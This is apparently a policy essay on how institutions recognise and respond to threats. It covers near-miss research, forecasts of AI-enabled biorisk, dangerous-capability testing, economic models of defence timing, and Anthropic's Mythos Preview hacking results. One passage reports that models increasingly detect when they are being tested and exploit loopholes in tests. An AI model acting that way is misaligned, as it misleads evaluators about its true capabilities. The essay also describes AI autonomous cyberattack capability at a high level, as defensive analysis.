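One might expect a narrow escape to persuade people where an expert's report does not. Experiments suggest that it often has the opposite effect. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to judge a fictional manager of a spacecraft project. To save time, the manager had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. Each participant read one of three endings:

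- the mission succeeded;
- the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived by luck;
- the flaw caused the problem, and the spacecraft was lost.

Dillon and Tinsley found that participants rated a lucky manager about as highly as a successful one, and rated a manager who lost the spacecraft significantly differently from both, although all three had made the same decisions. An organisation that judges its staff this way has little reason to investigate a near miss, because it has already counted it as a success.

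A second experiment tested whether near misses change what people do next. Participants running a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on when a dust storm was likely. The materials Dillon and Tinsley published with the paper show that everyone received data on how often rovers failed, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group more often chose the riskier option. The near misses changed how dangerous the drive felt but not the calculated odds, since both groups had the failure data.

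These missions were invented, so the size of the effect in a ministry or a pipeline company is uncertain. Outside the laboratory, people seldom know the true odds, so several escapes without harm are some evidence that the danger is smaller than they thought, but it is a mistake to treat a lucky escape as a sign of protection.

The effect of a near miss also depends on how people see it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found in 2012 that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then underestimate the danger and make riskier choices, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). Dillon calls this a "resilient" near miss, because the system seems to have withstood the threat. People are more likely to take precautions after a "vulnerable" near miss, which they see as a disaster that almost happened. Dillon believes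 the difference comes from how bad people feel the consequences would be, since their estimates of the likelihood change little.

The same incident report may alarm one official and reassure another. A gas pipeline hit by ransomware in 2020 was running again after two days. One manager could conclude that operators recover quickly, while another could conclude that the same attack on a larger pipeline would leave a whole region short of fuel. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* suggests that the reaction also depends on the reader's character. The researchers surveyed 298 people and built a ten-question scale of how people tend to interpret near misses, and the scale predicted reactions to a disaster scenario.

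*Interpreting Near Misses*, from AIHA, an association of workplace-health specialists, says that safety professionals are almost alone in routinely treating near misses as warnings before an accident happens. Most other people see a near miss as a false alarm. A report that gives only the actual damage, such as two days of lost service, encourages that view. Dillon's findings suggest that reports should also describe the damage that nearly happened.

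### Forecasts of AI and biological risk

Experts as well as officials can be slow to recognise a new capability. In 2024 many doubted that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, would help anyone make a biological weapon. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the public models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with access to the internet. A US national commission had reached a similar conclusion that January. Even with the right information, an attacker must still produce and release the pathogen. These were careful judgements about the models then available, but they gave no basis for predicting how long they would remain true.

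In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median expert put the chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent in 2028. The median rose to 1.5 per cent when the experts assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

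Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already reached that level in April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. The o3 model scored 43.8 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the virologists in direct comparisons.

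The experts also thought that defences could remove most of the added risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

A follow-up study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found the opposite mistake. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. One randomly chosen group had the internet, and the other also had LLMs, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and superforecasters to predict how many novices would complete all three main tasks.

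| | Median forecast | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and LLMs | 27% | 5.2% |

Virologists knew the laboratory work best but made the least accurate forecasts, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent. Superforecasters were the most accurate, with 8 and 16 per cent, though the groups of forecasters were small. The trial was also small, with about five successes in one group and four in the other, so it might have missed a modest effect of the LLMs in either direction.

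After seeing the results, 26 forecasters lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical future trial in which LLMs made success five times as likely, a result that would have raised the median to 0.7 per cent.

The two surveys suggest that people do not always follow their own conditional forecasts. In the first, the median expert said that a virology score like o3's would raise the risk fivefold. The second survey took place after o3 had achieved that score, and the median for 2028 was still 0.3 per cent. The panels differed, and the second also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, so this does not prove that anyone was inconsistent. Once the model existed, people may have decided that the test measured less than they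 had thought. That may be reasonable, but someone who decides this about every test in turn will never accept the warning.

### The evidence dilemma

AI makes it harder to decide when to believe a warning because the evidence goes out of date quickly. The laboratory trial used models from the summer of 2025, and developers had released stronger ones before policymakers could read the results. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change fast, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

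In July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel also warned that clear evidence may come too late to act on (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the international report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Tests before release are supposed to ease the dilemma by revealing a capability before anyone misuses it. But Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. The virology score and the laboratory trial illustrate how a test may overstate the danger. Tests may also miss a dangerous capability, because models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

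Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled how far such testing can lag behind the AI. They place dangers on a single scale from 0 to 10 and take the highest level that any test has detected as the estimate of how dangerous a system is. Evaluators can therefore underestimate a system but never overestimate it. The chance that they completely miss a system's crossing of a danger threshold is

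*C* = exp(−*K*)

where *K* is the combined sensitivity of all the tests above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is at level 5, AI advances by one level per step, and a strong testing programme is four times as sensitive as a weak one. When both programmes test evenly across the whole scale, the strong one detects the crossing after half a step on average. The weak one takes one and a half steps, if it detects the crossing at all. The results change sharply when good tests run out at some level:

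| Where good tests end | Chance of a miss, strong programme | Chance of a miss, weak programme |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the scale | Almost none | Just under 10% |
| One level above the threshold | About 10% | 40% |
| Below the threshold | Over 80% | Over 80% |

The numbers are illustrative, and a "step" is an amount of AI progress, not time. They illustrate how a strong programme loses nearly all its advantage if its good tests do not extend to the danger it is meant to find. This can easily happen, because it is hard to write a test for something no system can yet do.

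Bova and colleagues leave out false alarms to keep the mathematics simple, so in their model extra testing can only help. Lorden's formula includes false alarms but treats the quality of the evidence as given. Real evaluators have to deal with both false alarms and the quality of their evidence, and they also have to persuade somebody that the danger is real. Bova and colleagues warn that a developer with a tight deadline may dismiss the first sign of danger as a false positive and then work to justify the dismissal, even by running new tests. The original tests would then have detected the danger promptly without shortening the recognition lag. Such a dismissal is harder to defend if the developer has agreed beforehand which result will count as a warning.

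## When it pays to wait for an attack

An organisation can accept that a threat is real and still choose not to defend against it yet. Outsiders can't easily tell this from disbelief, because in both cases the organisation issues no rule and spends no money. Measured recognition lags therefore include some deliberate waiting. Better evidence may persuade an organisation that doubts the threat, but one that is waiting deliberately already believes the warning and has judged that defending now would cost more than it saves. Economists and computer scientists have modelled when that judgement is sound, but their assumptions suit card fraud much better than catastrophes.

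### The probability at which a defence pays for itself

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, set out the standard test for security spending. A defence is worth buying if

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability of a successful attack without the defence, *L* is the loss from that attack, *r* is the fraction of the loss the defence would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the defence. Suppose a defence costs $100 million and would prevent 40% of a $5 billion loss, saving $2 billion if the attack comes. It pays for itself if the probability of an attack during its lifetime is above 100 / 2,000, or 5%. An owner who takes the warning seriously but puts the probability at 2% can still decline to buy the defence.

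An analyst can use the test even when nobody knows *p*, by calculating the break-even value and judging whether the true value is likely to be higher. Mueller and Stewart did this for American spending on homeland security, which by 2009 was $75 billion a year higher than before the September 11 attacks. They assumed that the extra spending prevented 45% of the losses, which they considered a generous estimate.

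| Loss from one attack | Attacks the extra spending must avert to break even |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | 167 a year |
| $200 billion, as on September 11 | About one a year |
| $5 trillion, a nuclear bomb in a city centre | One in 30 years |

Mueller and Stewart concluded that the spending was excessive, since most terrorist attacks outside war zones are small and rare. But in the last row of the table, a nuclear attack on a city would justify the whole sum if its yearly chance were about 3%. They object to planning around such cases because officials who picture the worst outcome tend to stop asking how likely it is. That is a good reason to estimate *p* honestly, but it does not justify leaving out the largest values of *L*. The table also covers only the budget as a whole, and a cheap measure within it could easily be worth its cost.

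### What a month of waiting can be worth

A defender can often buy the same protection later, when it knows more, but the simple test treats the choice as now or never. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) analyses this choice as a "real option", meaning an opportunity to invest later without being obliged to.

In their example, which dates from 2003, a firm is thinking of hiring security consultants for the year. The fee is $1 million, with no refund and no discount for starting late. The consultants would prevent breaches worth either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and after one month the firm will know which. The expected gains are:

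Hire now: 12 × $120,000 − $1,000,000 = $440,000

Wait a month: ½ × (11 × $200,000 − $1,000,000) = $600,000

Hiring the consultants now passes the simple test, but waiting is worth $160,000 more. If the firm waits and the breaches turn out to be small, it avoids a contract that would have lost it $520,000. If they turn out to be large, it suffers $200,000 of breaches that the consultants would have prevented. The two outcomes are equally likely, so on average waiting saves $260,000 and costs $100,000.

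If the first month's breaches in the serious case would cost more than $520,000 and everything else stayed the same, the firm should hire at once instead of waiting.

Better information can also make waiting unnecessary. Gordon and colleagues suppose that the firm joins a group whose members share reports of their breaches, which let it identify the true case with 85% accuracy. The firm now hires immediately if the reports indicate large breaches and otherwise waits, which raises its expected gain to $646,000. If the reports were less than 72% accurate, the firm would wait whatever they indicated. Secrecy about attacks therefore gives even well-informed, sensible companies a reason to delay.

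Companies often behave as the theory predicts. After discovering a major breach in December 2013, the American retailer Target told investors that it would speed up a planned investment of about $100 million in chip-enabled payment cards and card readers. In four case studies, Gordon and colleagues found that firms increased their security spending immediately after a serious breach. This pattern is only weak evidence of deliberate waiting, because a company that had underestimated the danger would also spend more after a breach.

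### Letting attackers find the weakest point

The firm in that example does not know how much attacks will cost it. A defender may also not know where they will come. Böhme and Moore (2010) studied this problem with a model they call the iterated weakest link. The defender owns an asset worth $1 million that earns $50,000 a round, and the game proceeds as follows:

1. The asset faces 25 threats, each with its own defence. The defender knows the price of every defence but can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker. The cheapest attack should cost $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on.
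2. The true costs differ from these estimates by random amounts. With enough uncertainty, an attack that looks expensive may really be the cheapest.
3. The defender decides which defences to build.
4. The attacker, who knows the true costs, picks the cheapest route still open and uses it if the attack is profitable. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000.
5. The defender sees which route the attacker used and can block it before the next round.

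Without uncertainty, the defender should block the eleven cheapest routes. If the attacker gains what the defender loses, the twelfth isn't worth using, because it costs $26,000 and gains the attacker only $25,000. Under uncertainty, some of those eleven defences would block routes that nobody would use. The defender does better to build fewer and let attacks reveal which others it needs.

Böhme and Moore compared this defender with one who gets only a single chance to build:

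| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences built, single chance | Rounds with an attack | Defences built in advance, repeated rounds | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At uncertainty level 1, the defender that can react later suffers more attacks but gets a higher return on its security spending, 52.8% against 31.2% for the defender with a single chance. A breach therefore doesn't prove carelessness. At level 4, being able to react leads to more preparation. The defender with a single chance gives up because it knows too little about where to build, while the one that can fix mistakes later finds it worthwhile to build seven defences now.

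After British banks replaced signatures with PINs for card payments, fraud in shops fell as expected, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card present faster than the banks had foreseen. Many banks then began issuing devices that check PINs for online payments. They could learn from attacks as they happened because no single fraud threatened a bank's survival.

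A large upfront cost that cannot be recovered can be a reason either to wait or to defend early. In the consultants example, the firm had reason to wait because it could not recover the fee. But Böhme and Moore found that at moderate uncertainty, such sunk costs lead the defender to build more in advance, even when it can react later.

### Learning from each attack

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) examines how well a defender can do by only reacting to attacks. The researchers model a computer system as a network of steps an attacker can take, such as moving from a public web server to the customer database behind it. The defender has a fixed budget, and spending on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker but never blocks it completely.

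At first the defender knows nothing about the network and discovers a step only when an attacker uses it. After each attack, it moves some of its budget from steps that attackers have left alone to those they have used. Barth and colleagues compared this method with the best fixed plan, drawn up by somebody who knows the whole network from the start but can never revise the plan. Over *T* attacks, the attacker's average profit against the learning defender exceeds the average profit against the fixed plan by at most

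*B*√(ln *N* / 2*T*) + *B*(ln *N* + *m*) / *T*

where *B* is the budget, *N* is the number of steps, and *m* is higher when the steps are easier to defend. As *T* grows, the gap shrinks towards zero.

How fast the gap shrinks matters for rare attacks. With 100 steps and *m* equal to 1, the gap after ten attacks could be slightly larger than the whole budget, so the guarantee is almost useless. After 100 attacks the gap is at most 21% of the budget, and after 1,000 at most 5%. Waiting for that many attacks may be acceptable for a bank, which may see 1,000 attempted frauds in a day, but not for a country facing engineered pandemics.

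These are worst-case limits, and a learning defender can do far better than a planner who guesses wrong. Suppose only one of a company's 20 equally exposed databases contains anything worth stealing, and the company does not know which one. A planner would have to spread the budget evenly, so the attacker's return would be 20 times what it would be if all the money protected the right database. A learning defender finds out from the attacks which database to protect.

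According to Barth and colleagues, reacting performs about as well as the best fixed plan if no single attack is catastrophic and the defender can move its budget without penalty, as when a manager reassigns staff from firewalls to databases. The defender must also be able to see what attackers did. A company that overlooks an intrusion for many months, as SolarWinds did, cannot learn from it during that time. Even with good information, the defender should not spend its whole budget on stopping the latest attack, because attackers will switch to another target.

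Evidence from hospitals is less favourable to waiting. Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* describes a study of 2,386 American hospitals over five years. Security investments made before a breach were associated with fewer failures than those made in response to one, and were more cost-effective. Well-run hospitals may both invest early and suffer fewer breaches, so early spending may not explain the whole difference. The hospitals that reacted may also have acted in haste, without the gradual adjustment that the mathematics assumes. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that an organisation that waits will learn efficiently.

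### Attacks that leave no next round

In the weakest-link example, a successful attack costs the defender 2.5% of the asset's value, or half of what the asset earns in a round. When the loss is this small, waiting for an attack can be a reasonable way to find out where the system is weak. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that reacting is ill-suited to catastrophic attacks, because there is no "next round" in which to use the lesson.

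The consultants example changes in the same way. Suppose the serious case has a probability of only 1% but would bring a $100 million loss in the first month. On average, waiting would save the firm about $515,000 on an unneeded contract but cost it $1 million in damage. The firm should hire the consultants at once, even though it will almost certainly not need them.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, draws on earlier research to treat waiting as a true option only if the investor has a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a meaningful decision still to make. A defender facing a possible catastrophe may have the right to act later, but its losses have no such limit and there may be little left to protect. Irreversibility is then a reason to act early. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes between regulators learning about a technology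 by letting time pass and learning by letting companies scale it up. If the technology is dangerous, scaling it up may do permanent harm, so regulators keep their choices open by holding it back, whereas a defender who delays may lose choices.

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove that repeated testing and repair will eventually protect an AI system against each of a finite set of attacks, provided that every attack has a lasting chance of being discovered, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. They distinguish this from protection against all the attacks at the same time. The difference matters much more when a single unblocked attack could be disastrous than when it would only be a nuisance.

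The simple cost-benefit test can justify acting before any attack has occurred. In the biosecurity survey described earlier, the median expert put the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028. At an assumed value of $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths are a loss of $1 trillion, so the expected loss for that year is at least $3 billion. Measures that halved the expected loss would be worth at least $1.5 billion for that year alone. The 0.3% estimate is very uncertain, but refining it by waiting for such an epidemic would risk more than 100,000 deaths.

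**Harm to other people.** Waiting can be in a company's financial interest even when it is not in society's. Take the $100 million defence again, and suppose that its owner would bear only $500 million of the $5 billion loss. The owner's break-even probability is now 50%, while society's is still 5%. If everyone agrees that the probability is 10%, the public can reasonably object to a delay that makes financial sense for the owner.

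Böhme and Moore note that their model ignores such public costs and that governments may need to make up for them. The executives Gordon and colleagues interviewed gave little or no thought to harm outside their firms when deciding how much to spend on security. In the case studies, major breaches often reduced a firm's earnings that year but usually had no significant long-term financial effect. Owners who know this have less reason to pay for prevention, no matter how much a breach would harm their customers.

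Waiting also works better when attackers strike one victim at a time, because the first victim can warn the rest. Tampered software updates spread NotPetya and the Orion backdoor to many organisations before any of them could warn the others. A freely downloadable AI model with a new hacking ability could likewise let many attackers start in the same week. Barth and colleagues' result also covers several attackers who act independently, but each defender must still survive the attacks and have time between attacks to shift its budget. If hundreds of water companies were attacked at once, there would be too few specialists to help them all recover.

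Waiting does more harm when defences are slow to install. The ministry in the earlier water-utility example needed 15 months to choose and install its defences after accepting the threat. If it waited for the first attack, most plants would remain open to the same method for over a year afterwards. When an attacker changes methods, security staff can switch tasks within days, but money already spent on new pumps or control systems cannot be redirected.

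A limited trial is a middle course between waiting and full commitment. In the model of *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a company can pay for a trial that teaches it about its own needs and leaves the larger decision open. A ministry could fit the new defences at a few plants and train the installers there. It would waste little money if the threat faded, and could finish the remaining plants sooner if the threat persisted. But a trial protects only the plants in it, so a ministry that expects attacks on hundreds of plants within months should not rely on a trial alone.

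### A mandatory minimum

Waiting can also harm others by making attackers richer. Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, simulated an economy with 5,000 organisations, 50 ransomware groups and 200 insurers. In each round, an organisation spends money on security, buys insurance or does neither, whichever has the lowest expected loss. Security spending raises its chance of repelling an attack, but most of the benefit is gone by the next round. The attackers start with about a thousandth of their victims' wealth and need money to mount attacks. Hastings and Sethumadhavan took the starting values from real data on company size, ransoms and security budgets where they could.

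They ran each version 100 times. When organisations were free to choose, they lost all their wealth in every run, although each was making the best choice it could with the information it had. The results changed when a rule made every organisation spend a minimum share of its resources on security in each round:

| Required minimum | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Organisations lose everything, mostly to ransoms and recovery costs |
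| 1% | They still lose everything, but mostly through security spending |
| 2% | Attacks soon stop, and organisations keep a sizeable part of their wealth |
| 3% to 5% | Attacks also stop, but organisations waste more on security |

Under a rule that organisations spend 1% on security, which is roughly what real ones spend, the attackers survive by robbing small, weak targets while the other organisations exhaust their wealth on defence. At 2%, organisations can on average repel more than 70% of attacks by the tenth round, when they are still rich and therefore expensive to attack. The attackers run out of affordable targets before they can grow. Organisations also spend less on security in total than under the 1% rule, because the game ends much sooner. Compulsory insurance makes almost no difference to the outcome.

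Models of waiting to defend usually assume that the attacker's strength is fixed, so an attack harms only its victim. In this simulation, the ransom also pays for the next attack, so payments by early victims eventually endanger even organisations that defended themselves well. This is a stronger argument for a minimum standard of defence for all organisations than the carelessness of some companies.

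The 2% figure is not a reliable target. Hastings and Sethumadhavan do not claim that their main simulation, in which nobody creates new wealth, is strictly realistic. When they let organisations' wealth grow by at least 1% a round, the organisations outgrew their losses even though their defences fell to nothing. Organisations in the model also look only one round ahead, so part of the rule's advantage may come from correcting short-sightedness that some real companies do not have. The model's attackers stop when attacks are no longer profitable, whereas a government that wants to cripple a rival's power grid can keep attacking at a loss.

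How regulators impose a minimum may matter as much as its level. In the hospital study, outside pressure reduced the benefit of early security investments, so a company may get less protection from spending a required 2% than from spending the same amount voluntarily.

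## Defences begun before a damaging attack

Institutions sometimes start work on defences before any harm occurs, unlike in the pipeline case. Companies and governments repaired their computers before the year 2000, and they are now replacing encryption that no publicly known machine can break. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld an AI model that was unusually good at hacking so that defenders could use it first. In each case people accepted that the danger was real before it did serious damage, but they did not always build defences quickly.

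### The year-2000 problem

Programmers used to save memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would treat 1 January 2000 as a day in 1900. A payroll or pension system might then stop working or produce nonsense. The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about this in 1971. In February 1998 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to give the repairs the highest priority. The recognition lag (R), counted from Bemer's warning, was about 27 years, but it ended 23 months before the deadline.

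The Year 2000 computer problem was an unusually easy threat to accept because its cause and date were known, and a manager who doubted it could check by setting a test computer's clock forward. The US Commerce Department estimated American spending on the problem at about $100 billion.

The Year 2000 computer bug caused few problems on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about why. The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the spending on repairs was unnecessary, because countries and small firms that had done little also had few problems. Defenders of the repair effort reply that those who started late used software that others had already fixed. Some of the remaining faults did harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that miscalculated mothers' ages gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

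Both sides may be partly right. An office could safely wait for a minor program to fail before fixing it, but banks' payment systems would all have failed on the same day, with too few programmers to repair them. The dispute is unlikely to end, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the advance repairs.

### Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

Banks, browsers and governments rely on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network and check each other's identity. Its security depends on calculations that ordinary computers can't finish in any useful time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could do these calculations quickly.

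NIST asked cryptographers for replacements in December 2016. It received 82 proposals and let specialists around the world try to break them. This took years but was worth it: in 2022 researchers broke two of the advanced candidates, Rainbow and SIKE, with ordinary computers. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024. Governments have set long deadlines for adopting them:

| Source | Deadline |
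|---|---|
| US presidential memorandum, 2022 | Remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035 |
| Draft NIST plan, 2024 | Discourage the most common older methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035 |
| British National Cyber Security Centre, 2025 | Find the affected systems by 2028, move the most important by 2031 and the rest by 2035 |

The recognition lag (R) lasted 22 years, from Shor's result to NIST's request. The decision lag (D) was seven years and eight months, and the implementation lag (I) will be about eleven years if agencies meet the 2035 date. The effective hardening time (H) would then be about 41 years. For readiness, recognition was still early, because it came before any attacker was known to have a quantum computer capable of the attack.

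Attackers can shorten the time available by copying encrypted messages now and decrypting them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality. Defenders are too late if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is how many years the data must stay secret, *y* is how many years the replacement takes, and *z* is how many years remain until somebody has the quantum computer. Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for ten years and finishes replacing its encryption in 2035, eleven years after the standards appeared. A quantum computer built at any time before 2045 could then expose some of those records.

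AI may also find weaknesses that an attacker can exploit without a quantum computer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and to find a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affects any system in use. HAWK had been a candidate in a later NIST competition, and a flaw found at that stage does far less harm than one found after millions of devices depend on the scheme.

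Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack on a weaker version of HAWK runs in a few hours, so anyone with the code can check whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but human experts often still have to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

If one of the new methods turns out to be weak after it comes into use, organisations will have to replace it too. Those that have made their cryptography easy to swap will do this faster than those that have only installed the latest standard.

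### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company instead gave access to large technology firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered these partners up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

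In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. It did most of this work without human guidance.

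Britain's AISI tested the model independently and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had it attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

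The simulated networks were easier to attack than well-run real ones because no staff defended them, the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, and each test began with the model already inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences.

By May AISI had tested a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the company-network attack in six of ten attempts. In three of ten attempts, it also completed a second simulation, based on industrial equipment, which the earlier version had failed to complete. In February AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above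 that trend.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 22 May, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (high or critical severity) in their own software. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions before with an earlier model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

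Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects and followed the flaws that the model rated as serious:

| Stage | Number by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Flaws that the model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |

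Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain the projects, and they had fixed 75. It gave three reasons for the low number:

- Most reports were recent, and by convention maintainers have 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw.
- Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing some repairs.
- The maintainers were overloaded, partly by poor reports that other people had generated with AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

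Later figures help to distinguish between these reasons, but they cover flaws of every severity, so the right comparison is with the May totals for all severities. Coopersmith (2026) quoted those totals at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) last updated its dashboard on 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
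| Flaws known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws fixed doubled, but the number still open tripled. Over those five months Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. Overload is probably the main cause of this gap, though unannounced repairs may account for some of it. The 90-day convention cannot explain the gap, because the 90 days had ended by 20 August for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 repairs were to those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39 per cent of them.

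A fix protects people only after they install it. Ament and colleagues showed with Firefox that an AI model can turn a published fix into a working attack on anyone who has not yet updated. Finding vulnerabilities faster therefore gives attackers more published fixes to study, and the people who run affected systems have to install them sooner.

Companies that repaired their own code did better. Customers of another Anthropic product, who did not have to persuade outside volunteers to read their reports, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available model. Most of Anthropic's support came as model credits, worth up to $100 million, compared with $4 million in cash for open-source security organisations. Partners used some of the credits to write repairs, but a project without enough people to review those repairs needs staff time more than another scan.

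### Doubts about a developer's own account

Anthropic built Mythos, sells access to it and published most of the evidence that it was dangerous. After the argument over GPT-2, sceptics had reason to suspect another publicity exercise. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He accepted that it was finding some dangerous flaws, but considered the data suspicious and objected that Anthropic withheld the details.

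AISI's tests answer part of this criticism by confirming that the model could carry out long attacks, but they show less clearly how far it was ahead of its rivals. GPT-5.5 completed the company-network attack in three of ten attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview and half as many as the newer one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics pointed to a range of hacking tests on which the two models performed equally well. If several companies were about to reach this ability, there was more reason to harden systems, but withholding one model would gain less time.

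The severity figures deserve more caution. Reviewers, usually from outside security firms and sometimes from Anthropic, confirmed as serious only 62 per cent of the flaws that the model had rated serious. About five months into the project, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of them serious, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

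Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 repairs while its detailed list showed only 202. In 18 cases maintainers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about software flaws and so has a commercial interest, but anyone can compare the public lists. The discrepancies are a reason to distrust precise totals, but they don't cast much doubt on the basic finding, because a maintainer who repairs a flaw has usually confirmed that it exists.

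Anthropic cannot publish the details of an unrepaired flaw without helping attackers, so it has published a coded fingerprint of each finding, which outsiders can later compare with the full details. A match will show that Anthropic did not change the finding afterwards, but not how serious it is. To judge severity, officials need access for independent testers, as AISI had, and ratings from the software's maintainers.

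### The official response from April to August 2026

The US government responded with a mixture of orders, offers and restrictions, which changed direction several times:

| Date in 2026 | Days after 7 April | Measure | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | 56 | Executive order on AI and security | Federal agencies |
| 10 June | 64 | Directive on repairing flaws | Federal civilian agencies |
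| 12 June | 66 | Ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models | Anthropic |
| 22 June | 76 | Five Eyes warning | Nobody |
| 30 June | 84 | End of the ban | – |
| 14 July | 98 | Launch of the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse | Nobody |
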